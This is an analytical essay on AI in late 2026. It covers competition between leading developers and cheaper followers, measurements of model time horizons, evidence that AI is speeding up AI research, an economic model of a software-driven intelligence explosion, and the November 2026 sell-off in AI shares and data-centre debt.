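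Price is unlikely to have driven OpenAI's customers to Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's own graphs showed GPT-6.2 reaching most scores at a far lower cost than Anthropic's models. Users complained that GPT-6.2 was very intelligent but bad at working out what they wanted. A company that loses customers to a more expensive model has a problem with its product, which competition from cheap Chinese models would not explain.

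GPT-6.2 is probably not the whole explanation either. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in late October, it still compared its model with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 probably came out too late to explain the lack of growth in most of October. OpenAI's method of calculating annualised revenue may explain part of that lack of growth. It adds subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent use, so a burst of interest in GPT-6 would have inflated the September figure. GPT-6.2 also uses fewer tokens for a given task, which lowers revenue from customers who pay by the token unless they give it more work.

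Cheap models may still have played some part, since businesses that pay through Ramp had already begun to move away from frontier models in August. OpenAI had been cutting prices since June, which Freedom Bunker interprets as an attempt to defend OpenAI's market share. The evidence so far suggests that the two leaders are competing mainly with each other and that cheaper rivals are having a smaller effect, which would be easier to see if both leaders stopped growing at once.

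### Who pays for the next frontier model?

A leader has to recover the cost of a new model before a cheap substitute arrives, which requires roughly that

monthly profit from the model × months without a substitute > cost of developing it

If a model costs $3 billion to develop and has the market to itself for ten months, it must earn a profit of $300 million a month in that time to recover the cost. If followers need only five months to catch up, it must earn $600 million a month. A shorter lag therefore raises the monthly profit that leaders need, even if they lose no customers before followers catch up.

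Leaders have partly held off cheaper followers by releasing models faster. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the previous one. At that pace, a follower four months behind matches a model that the leaders have already replaced twice. Customers who need the best model keep paying for it, but each model has less time to earn back its cost.

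Leaders can also defend themselves by making their models harder to copy. They now hide much of their models' reasoning, and scaling01 suspects that in the summer of 2026 they were holding back their most capable models, though mainly because they feared legal trouble over dangerous abilities. Keeping a model inside the company prevents rivals from distilling it through customer accounts, but the company then earns no revenue from customers for that model.

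For now, investors cover the difference. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share offering, and OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. OpenAI has committed to buying about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its annualised revenue in November. Investors have become less generous, and OpenAI had to reduce the size of its latest funding round and its target valuation.

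Large companies with other businesses can withstand copying for longer than specialist developers can. Google and Meta can pay for models with advertising revenue, and Amazon can give Ergo away and still earn money by renting out the computers that run it. If copying ruined the specialists, a few giant companies could be left building frontier models to support their other products.

Followers also need to raise money, and Lambert expects Chinese developers of open-weight models to be the first to have trouble doing so, possibly before the end of 2026, with the effects on their models appearing three to nine months later. Moonshot was planning to sell shares in Hong Kong, and Alibaba offers its largest Qwen 4 model only as a paid service. Governments that do not want to depend on a few American companies might pay for open models instead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes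 a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released all of it, including the data.

If the leaders did cut back, followers would soon catch up and would then have to pay for new advances themselves. Moonshot would struggle, because its annual recurring revenue in June was about $300 million, a tenth of the $3 billion assumed above for a single model.

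## Has a decisive breakthrough begun?

Copying would threaten leading developers much less if their own models began to improve several times faster. Whether this has started depends partly on what counts as a breakthrough. People use the word for a single new method, a run of results that earlier models could not have produced, and acceleration that is self-sustaining because AI does the research that improves AI.

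A new method can speed up AI progress without leading to anything further. This happened in 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models and, as Epoch AI found, several measures of capability began to rise faster. Epoch AI warned that the speed-up may be narrower than it looks, since its evidence came mostly from mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. DeepSeek's R1 made the method cheap and public but did not introduce it.

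The mathematical proofs of November 2026 were plainly beyond earlier models. The evidence for self-sustaining acceleration is much weaker, although at least one company, Anthropic, seems to have sped up considerably.

### How fast are models improving?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons by giving the same tasks to people and to models. It recruits professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, forbids most of them to use AI assistants, and pays them extra for succeeding and for working fast. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded, so successful attempts of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

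*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with METR's previous estimate of 4.3 months (131 days) for the years since 2023. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

If the baseline doubling time for 2026 is 3.6 months, the breakthrough path requires a doubling time below 1.8 months for a full year, enough for the horizon to grow about 100-fold. Even without further acceleration, the steady disruption path produces the same growth in two years. A horizon of 27 hours would become about 2,700 hours by November 2028, well over a year of full-time work.

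The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) mentions a model whose horizon could have been from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. One possible bias remained untested. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could change too.

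A larger doubt is that METR's tasks mostly have a clear goal, automatic scoring and little outside context. METR also tried some tasks that need judgment, and models did worse on them. Its staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

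Measurements of real work give much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed its own researchers' tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents therefore have an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about two to three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. But they succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. On METR's trend, it would have nearly quadrupled, which these figures neither confirm nor rule out.

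If the horizon in real work stays at a tenth of the measured one, it trails by only about a year, because a tenfold gap is a little over three doublings. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. At 80% success, Naam finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those observed inside OpenAI and 41 times those observed inside Google, and that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters' charts predicted. An 80% standard is sensible for a company that has to clean up after failures. But four months of data from one company are too little to settle whether the lag is constant.

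### The proofs of November 2026

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He worked with Claude and guided the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*.

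Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question had been open since the late 1970s and concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, then

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

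The determinant and the permanent look almost alike, and for a grid with 20 rows, each combines about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant has a shortcut that needs only a few thousand operations, but the new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. As the grid grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent eventually exceeds any fixed power of the number of rows.

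Results like these are better evidence of ability than a test score, because nobody could have trained a model on the answers. They are weaker evidence that progress has sped up, because a model improving at a constant rate would solve none of a set of very hard problems for years, then several within months as it reached the level they require. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez reports METR's observation that mathematics scores had not begun rising much faster even as models were solving famous problems. Progress may still have sped up, since scores have little room to rise on tests that models have nearly mastered.

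Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A program can check a proof within minutes, and a model can easily try again if the proof fails. A researcher trying to improve a frontier model has to choose which idea to test, often on thousands of chips, and may wait weeks for an ambiguous result. The proofs would be stronger evidence about AI research if the same ability carried over to such choices, but models were weakest at these in METR's judgment tasks.

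### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR based part of this judgment on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives several of the alternatives in this table:

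| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Philosopher Toby Ord's reading of Anthropic's scores | 1.4 times |

Ord objects that Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. A line drawn through that jump makes the trend look steeper than it is. METR gives two possible explanations for the figure for all developers. Anthropic may have been catching up after scores that understated its earlier models, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caution that growth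 from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

Even so, the pace seems likely to be at least 1.4 times the earlier one. Rodriguez reports that Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked METR's result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

The cause is harder to establish. METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by expanding its training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it about 1.8-fold. Progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with that guess. But METR thinks other causes played a large part at first.

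Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

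METR said it took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on Anthropic's permission for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics have questioned whether METR can act as a check under that arrangement. But METR's conclusion was more alarming than Anthropic's had been, whereas a biased evaluator might be expected to reassure the public. In August, Anthropic had reported that its models had not yet doubled the pace of progress, the point at which it planned stronger safeguards. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that July's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic later stated in its share-offering documents that it had crossed the threshold, basing this partly on what it expected from its next models.

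That still falls short of a breakthrough path, which would require the pace to double from its 2026 baseline. The acceleration began in late 2025, so that baseline already includes most of it. A company that doubled its pace then and has held it steady since would need to double it again.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. To make the estimate, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic sorted all the research and development work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time it took. Anthropic's own models then rated how far Claude had automated each category.

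This measure is better than most because it starts from the whole job. Its weakness is that a model does the grading, and its standard for what counts as leading a task may differ from a researcher's. Anthropic published only total shares, without the list of tasks or the rating of each, so outsiders can't regrade a sample.

Other measures depend even more on interpretation. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. In its October securities filing, the company reported a third-quarter figure above 45 times. Nothing suggests that its models improved five times faster in one quarter, so lines of code have become a poor guide to progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.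 METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers value the help. In October, the median researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

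METR also tried to measure contributions to research directly. It compared what people and AI agents had to spend for the same improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and most of that time went to ideas that failed. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

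These gains are small, but volunteers had already made the program more than 20 times faster, so further improvements were hard for anyone to find. The models also predate GPT-6 and Mythos 5.2. The method is more useful than the result because it includes the resources spent on failed ideas, which measures of code or hours leave out.

### When would acceleration sustain itself?

A software-driven intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating with no growth in chips or human researchers. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, set out the conditions for one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. His model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and only people can do the rest. Efficiency is how much research work a given stock of chips supplies on the tasks AI can do.

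Research needs all the tasks, so a surplus of work on one makes up poorly for a shortage on another. If L is the number of human researchers, X is the work of AI expressed in human researchers, and a is the share of tasks that AI can do, two limits apply:

research output ≤ L + X

research output ≤ L / (1 − a)^2.56

The exponent depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. It is 2.56 at Tadepalli's preferred value for this substitutability, which he took from models of the wider economy because nobody has estimated it for AI research.

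Consider a company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 1,000. Its output can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers, even if AI can do nearly every task, because the chips have to cover more tasks with the same amount of work. Now suppose that the company has unlimited AI labour instead. People then hold everything up on the tasks that AI can't do:

| Share of tasks that AI can do | Greatest possible research output, compared with people alone |
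|---|---|
| 26% | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 5.9 times |
| 75% | 35 times |
| 90% | 370 times |

The first row uses Anthropic's estimate for August, and its limit is close to the doubling that METR found. The match may be a coincidence, because "led by Claude" is a looser standard than "AI can do the task", and Claude also assists with work that people lead. But it still shows that the pace can be expected to roughly double at most while people lead three-quarters of the work.

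### Why both returns must exceed one

Sustained acceleration also has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Researchers can discover a given improvement only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. Tadepalli therefore asks how much the supply of AI labour grows when the total research done so far doubles. If the supply more than doubles, progress speeds up, because there is enough extra labour to complete the next doubling of research in less time. If it grows by less than that, progress slows.

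The same test applies to the limit that human tasks impose. Both returns must exceed 1, because fast gains in efficiency cannot help for long if people still have to do a large share of the work, and neither can AI that does every task if there is too little of it.

Tadepalli estimates them from growth rates in recent years, expressed as natural logarithms:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research staff = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

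The 0.92 corresponds to efficiency rising 2.5-fold a year, and the 0.86 to staff at leading companies growing 2.4-fold. The capability calculation needs more steps:

capability returns = (k × s × growth of time horizon) / (0.39 × growth of research staff)

Here 0.39 reflects how poorly one task can replace another. The time horizon grows at a rate of 1.93 per year, based on METR's doubling time of 131 days. A share s = 0.46 of that growth comes from better software rather than more chips. The number k determines how much the automated share of work rises as the horizon gets longer. Its value of 1.31 implies that each doubling of the horizon removes 60% of the work that only people could do before. The result is 3.45.

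Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges. Both central estimates are above 1, but the 95% intervals are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
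| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The comparison between the two returns is more robust. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so it is the more likely bottleneck. Knowing efficiency's growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the time horizon's growth rate would remove almost none.

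METR's doubling time therefore matters little here. Using 3.6 months instead of 131 days raises the capability returns to about 4.1 but doesn't change the efficiency returns.

The capability estimate rests on few tasks and fits poorly with Anthropic's figures. Tadepalli obtained k from just 15 of METR's timed tasks, those longer than four hours. Extending the resulting curve to a horizon of 27 hours would mean that AI could already do about 94% of research work. Anthropic's estimate of 26% corresponds to a horizon of only four hours on the same distribution, much nearer to what OpenAI observed in its own research. The explosion condition depends on the growth of the horizon, not its level, so a constant lag would not affect it. If Naam is right that the lag is growing, the true capability returns are lower than 3.45, though they would have to fall by more than two-thirds to become the bottleneck.

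### What efficiency shocks contribute

Efficiency in Tadepalli's model means doing the same work with less inference, which is also what made DeepSeek's models cheap to run. If a company copies a method that cuts the compute needed for each answer to a tenth, it can run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips. A compressed cache or a sparser mixture of experts can therefore speed up research even if it doesn't make any single model more capable.

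A single saving is still only a step. The model's condition concerns the rate at which savings keep coming, and the central estimate of staff growth puts the break-even point at about 2.4-fold a year. The uncertain rates of efficiency progress discussed earlier therefore lead to opposite conclusions:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.81 |
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli's central estimate) | 1.07 |
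| 3-fold | 1.28 |
| 4-fold (Amodei's guess in early 2025) | 1.61 |
| 10-fold (Ho's guess) | 2.68 |

Some of these rates describe training rather than inference, so the higher rows are only rough guides. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain from K2 to K3 would put K3 almost exactly on the central estimate, so in this model even an ordinary rate of improvement may be just enough for an explosion. At the central estimate, a 6% cut in the efficiency returns would prevent an explosion.

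Part of the measured progress depended on growing training budgets. Tadepalli includes an estimate of the gains that do not depend on scale, only 2.6-fold over the eleven years to 2023, but gives it a weight of one-sixth. If it were the right measure, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1, which would rule out an explosion. The estimate is too pessimistic for a company that already owns an enormous number of chips, because the company can still discover methods that work at its present scale. But a software-driven explosion, by definition, happens with a fixed chip stock, so the company would no longer get the gains that came from moving to larger budgets.

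### Do the largest advances need large experiments?

In the model, compute includes only the chips that run the AI researchers, not the chips that test their ideas and train the next AI model. If those other chips are the scarce input, a million more AI researchers would mostly produce more untested ideas.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives reasons to expect such a queue. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago sorted the improvements in several families of language models by whether they help small models or only large ones. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, offered little when its inventor tested it on small models in 2019, but it became valuable once models were large enough for memory to be a problem.

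They also tested several improvements on a small version of GPT-2, with 165 million parameters, and measured how much extra compute the model would need to do as well without them. Three methods that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Josephson estimates that the transformer's gain is 10 to 50 times or more at large scale, and attributes perhaps 99% of all past gains to methods that depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues, who studied progress from 2012 to 2023, reached a similar conclusion with a lower figure.

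A method that takes a lot of compute to benefit from may not take a lot to find. Tom Davidson, a researcher on intelligence explosions, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also points out that algorithmic progress did not slow as full frontier-scale runs became rarer. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal an effect that a university would miss. Josephson thereby concedes that researchers can do without constant frontier runs, but a company with a fixed stock of chips could still run only a limited number of these medium-sized experiments.

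The available estimates don't resolve the dispute. Tadepalli cites a study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu of how easily research labour can replace research compute. When they used a company's total research compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means labour replaced compute easily. When they measured compute by the number of frontier-scale experiments it could support, the elasticity was −0.10, in effect zero. In that case, adding researchers without chips, or chips without researchers, achieves nothing.

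Counting experiment compute as an input would also lower the efficiency returns, from 1.07 to 0.80, using Tadepalli's growth rate of 1.15 for the combined input. By that measure, recent progress depended so heavily on additional chips that software alone could not have kept it accelerating.

METR looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no evidence that compute for training or experiments, data, or a shortage of algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. METR said its view had changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Because Anthropic's compute was still growing fast, the finding fits continued acceleration over the next year better than it fits an explosion on a fixed number of chips.

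Josephson's evidence and Tadepalli's model may both miss the main way AI could speed up research, which is by choosing better experiments. Josephson's team studied the first stage of training and left out reinforcement learning, which often involves many experiments on smaller models. Tadepalli counts only tasks that people can already do, and treats AI that chooses experiments better than the best researchers as merely more efficient. Better choices would get more research out of a fixed stock of chips, because most ideas fail and each failure uses compute. In the NanoGPT contest, the maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle but that many were not very original.

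## Was AI investment a bubble, and did it burst in November 2026?

A bubble exists when no reasonable forecast of profit can justify share prices or building plans. A fall in prices does not prove there was a bubble, because forecasts and interest rates can change for good reasons. A bubble can also form around a technology that works. In a speech on 16 November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a scenario in which AI vastly improves productivity but investors get smaller or later returns than they expected. *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) reproduces long extracts from the speech.

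Overpriced shares, overbuilt capacity and fragile borrowing often come together, but each can occur alone.

| Fault | Test | How it could occur alone |
|---|---|---|
| Overpriced shares | The price assumes profits well above any defensible forecast | A company with full data centres and no debt has shares that cost 100 times its profit |
| Overbuilt capacity | Chips stand idle or earn less than they cost | A rich company builds too much with its own cash |
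| Fragile borrowing | Borrowers need new loans or a supplier's guarantee to meet their payments | A busy data centre has to repay a loan just when lenders have become cautious |

If a bubble burst in November 2026, it was in AI share prices and not in AI construction. By 4 December, AI shares had fallen steeply and some weaker companies could no longer borrow on acceptable terms. But chips were still scarce, and the largest cloud companies planned to spend more in 2027 than in 2026.

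Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reported in July that the Bank of England had named three conditions for investors' bets on AI to pay off: widespread profitable adoption, effective construction of new infrastructure and easy access to finance. By November, investors had reasons to doubt each of them.

### From the October record to 4 December

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index weighted towards technology companies, reached a record on 6 October, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). About a week later, a chart spread on social media showing the yields on bonds issued by CoreWeave, which borrows to build data centres and rents out their computing capacity. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, and the chart showed that investors wanted a higher return for holding the company's debt. CoreWeave's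 shares and bonds fell sharply, and AI shares around the world followed (Investing News Network, 2026), even though Nvidia had agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell.

Selling grew heavier after the American midterm elections. On Thursday 5 November, the Philadelphia semiconductor index fell by as much as 11.2% during the day and Nvidia by 9%. By then, CoreWeave and Nebius, a similar company, had lost at least half their value since 6 October.

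| Week ending | Nasdaq Composite | Change on the week | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November | 24,579 | | Democrats win the midterm elections |
| 13 November | 25,136 | +2.3% | CoreWeave's results reassure investors; Nvidia's chief executive resigns |
| 20 November | 22,618 | −10.0% | Nvidia reports that its revenue has doubled |
| 27 November | 24,130 | +6.7% | Nvidia's chief executive returns |
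| 4 December | 24,187 | +0.2% | OpenAI's revenue stalls; Nvidia may file its accounts late |

The closing levels come from Associated Press summaries in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/13/2026* (2026) and the later editions for 27 November and 4 December. The 10% fall was the Nasdaq's worst week since March 2020, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nasdaq Drops 1.8% as Nvidia Tumbles 5% and Chip Stocks Retreat*. The small gain in the last row came despite a 2.4% fall on the Friday.

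Chip shares fell much further than the market. According to NDTV Profit (2026), a 27 November note from the Indian brokerage JM Financial put the chip index 40.1% below its 2026 peak, South Korea's main index 48.5% below, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, only 8.1% below.

Yet the chip index was still 32% higher on 4 December than at the start of the year, even after falling 6.4% that day, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). If it was still about 40% below its peak, as it had been a week earlier, its peak was roughly 1.32 / 0.6 = 2.2 times its January level.

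Anthropic's initial public offering during this period was the largest on record, and its shares sold at a price above the planned range. They briefly fell below that price on 24 November, but by 1 December they were about 14% above it. On 4 December they rose 4.1% while Nvidia's fell 7.8%. Investors who had lost faith in AI altogether would hardly have bought $81 billion of shares in a company whose only business is AI. Investors seem to have become more selective, especially about companies that need to borrow.

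### Interest rates, elections and Nvidia's chief executive

Higher interest rates can lower share prices even when nobody has changed their mind about AI. If a company's profits grow steadily and it pays them all out, a simple formula gives the value of its shares:

value = next year's profit / (r − g)

Here r is the yearly return investors require and g is the growth rate of profits. With r at 9% and g at 5%, the shares are worth 25 times next year's profit. If r rises to 10%, they are worth 20 times that profit, a fifth less.

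The Federal Reserve raised rates in late summer for the first time since 2023, and JM Financial lists the cost of money among its three causes of the sell-off. The timing doesn't fit well with the simplest version of this explanation, because the yield on ten-year US government bonds had already touched 5% on 14 September, three weeks before the Nasdaq's record (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). On 4 December it was almost the same, at 5.01% (The Brussels Times, *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*). But lenders had come to want a larger extra return from weaker AI companies. The price of insurance against a default by CoreWeave reached a record in early November and was still setting new records late in the month.

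JM Financial also names the quality of the financing and political permission to build as causes. Voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028 at risk. Such limits would reduce chip sales, but they could also raise the value of existing data centres, which would face less competition. Shares of data-centre operators still fell by more than 14% on 5 November, presumably because investors had valued the operators for the sites they planned to build.

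Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his personal conduct. When the board reinstated him on 23 November, Nvidia's shares rose 31% and the Nasdaq 6.5% in one day. His absence clearly added to the losses in the worst week, but it cannot explain the selling in October and early November.

Doubts about returns persisted throughout the period. On 4 December the main concern was OpenAI's stalled revenue, although NDTV Profit pointed out that one customer's trouble does not prove that demand for AI has collapsed.

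The reported causes of the autumn fall did not include an efficiency shock. Investing News Network lists Kimi K3 as a trigger of July's fall, but attributes the autumn fall mainly to the cost of financing data centres. Moonshot published the parameters of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the first of two days of heavy selling, but Reuters attributed the selling to the election and worries about financing. Cheap models may have contributed indirectly if customers switching to them made investors less confident about the leading companies' revenue. That effect would be steady disruption rather than a sudden change in beliefs about cost.

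The pattern of losses is also weak evidence against an efficiency shock. On 14 September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, the chip index fell by almost 6% while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. Investors apparently thought these three companies would gain if they could spend less, as some did after DeepSeek's R1. But on 5 November, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all fell by 2% or more, so investors were not treating the news as a saving for the companies that buy chips.

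### Were the shares overpriced?

Profits did not fall when share prices did. Nvidia's revenue doubled to $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November, beating its own forecast by a record $7.8 billion. Revenue at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, grew by 41%, and analysts raised their forecasts of its 2027 earnings by 7% within a month. JM Financial concluded that the fall in share prices was "not an earnings sell-off".

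By late November, Nvidia's shares cost about 13 times the next year's forecast profit, the lowest ratio in five years. In the formula above, a ratio of 13 means r − g is 1/13, or 7.7%. An investor who wants 10% a year needs profits to grow by only 2.3% a year after the forecast year. That is modest for a company that has just doubled its revenue, so it is hard to call the price a bubble if the forecast is roughly right.

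But the forecast depends on other companies' building plans, because Nvidia's sales are their capital expenditure. If they cut back and Nvidia's profit settled at half the forecast, the same share price would be 26 times profit, and justifying it would require growth of about 6.2% a year. Shares in businesses that depend on investment cycles often look cheapest just before profits fall, so a ratio of 13 may mean investors already doubt the forecast.

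The Bank of England has been less reassuring about the market as a whole. In December 2025, its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) described American share valuations as close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added in July that the earnings forecasts behind AI shares were "highly uncertain". Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank still considered valuations stretched on 26 November, after most of the fall. This is compatible with Nvidia's low ratio because the Bank was judging whole markets, in which many companies need AI profits they do not yet earn.

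The fall from the peak is weak evidence that chip shares were overpriced in October. Profit forecasts were rising while prices fell, and prices alone can't show whether investors had been paying too much for those profits before the fall or were paying too little afterwards.

### Paying for data centres with debt

In the September quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capital expenditure than they generated in operating cash flow, the money a business brings in before it invests. They had to cover the difference with savings or outside money. An advisory panel at the New York Fed (2026) had already noted in May that the cloud companies' need for capital increasingly exceeded the cash they generated.

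Companies had issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, according to a Federal Reserve report summarised in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026). That is about five times the total for all of 2023, and nearly a third of all new investment-grade debt from non-financial companies. Barr expected the seven largest AI companies to owe more than $800 billion by the end of the year.

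Their other commitments are much larger. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put these at $3 trillion, which does not appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets. More than $1 trillion of this is leases that have been signed but have not started, and the rest is guarantees and contracts with fixed payments, according to UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*. The total is the most the companies could have to pay over many years, without discounting later payments, so it is not comparable with $3 trillion of debt. Much of it also pays for electricity and computing that the companies expect to use.

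Meta's Hyperion data centre, described in *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), shows how such a commitment arises. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, an investment firm, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion of the roughly $30 billion the project will cost. Meta will rent the site from 2029 in a series of four-year leases. It can leave at the end of any lease, but if the site then sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta has to pay the difference under what is called a residual value guarantee.

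Lenders therefore have almost as much protection as if Meta had signed a 20-year lease. But under American accounting rules, Meta records neither the future leases nor the guarantee as a liability, even though it will certainly have to honour one or the other. The loan costs 6.58% a year, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. That difference comes to over $5 billion in extra interest over the life of the loan. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the higher rate because investors value it as a software company and might value it less if it carried the debt itself.

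### Suppliers that finance their customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a smaller AI company, which uses the money to buy chips or computing from the same supplier, as Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) explains. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in a developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but it has got back only the cash it invested, so it has in effect exchanged chips for shares. This exchange may turn out very well if the developer later finds enough paying customers, but if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment.

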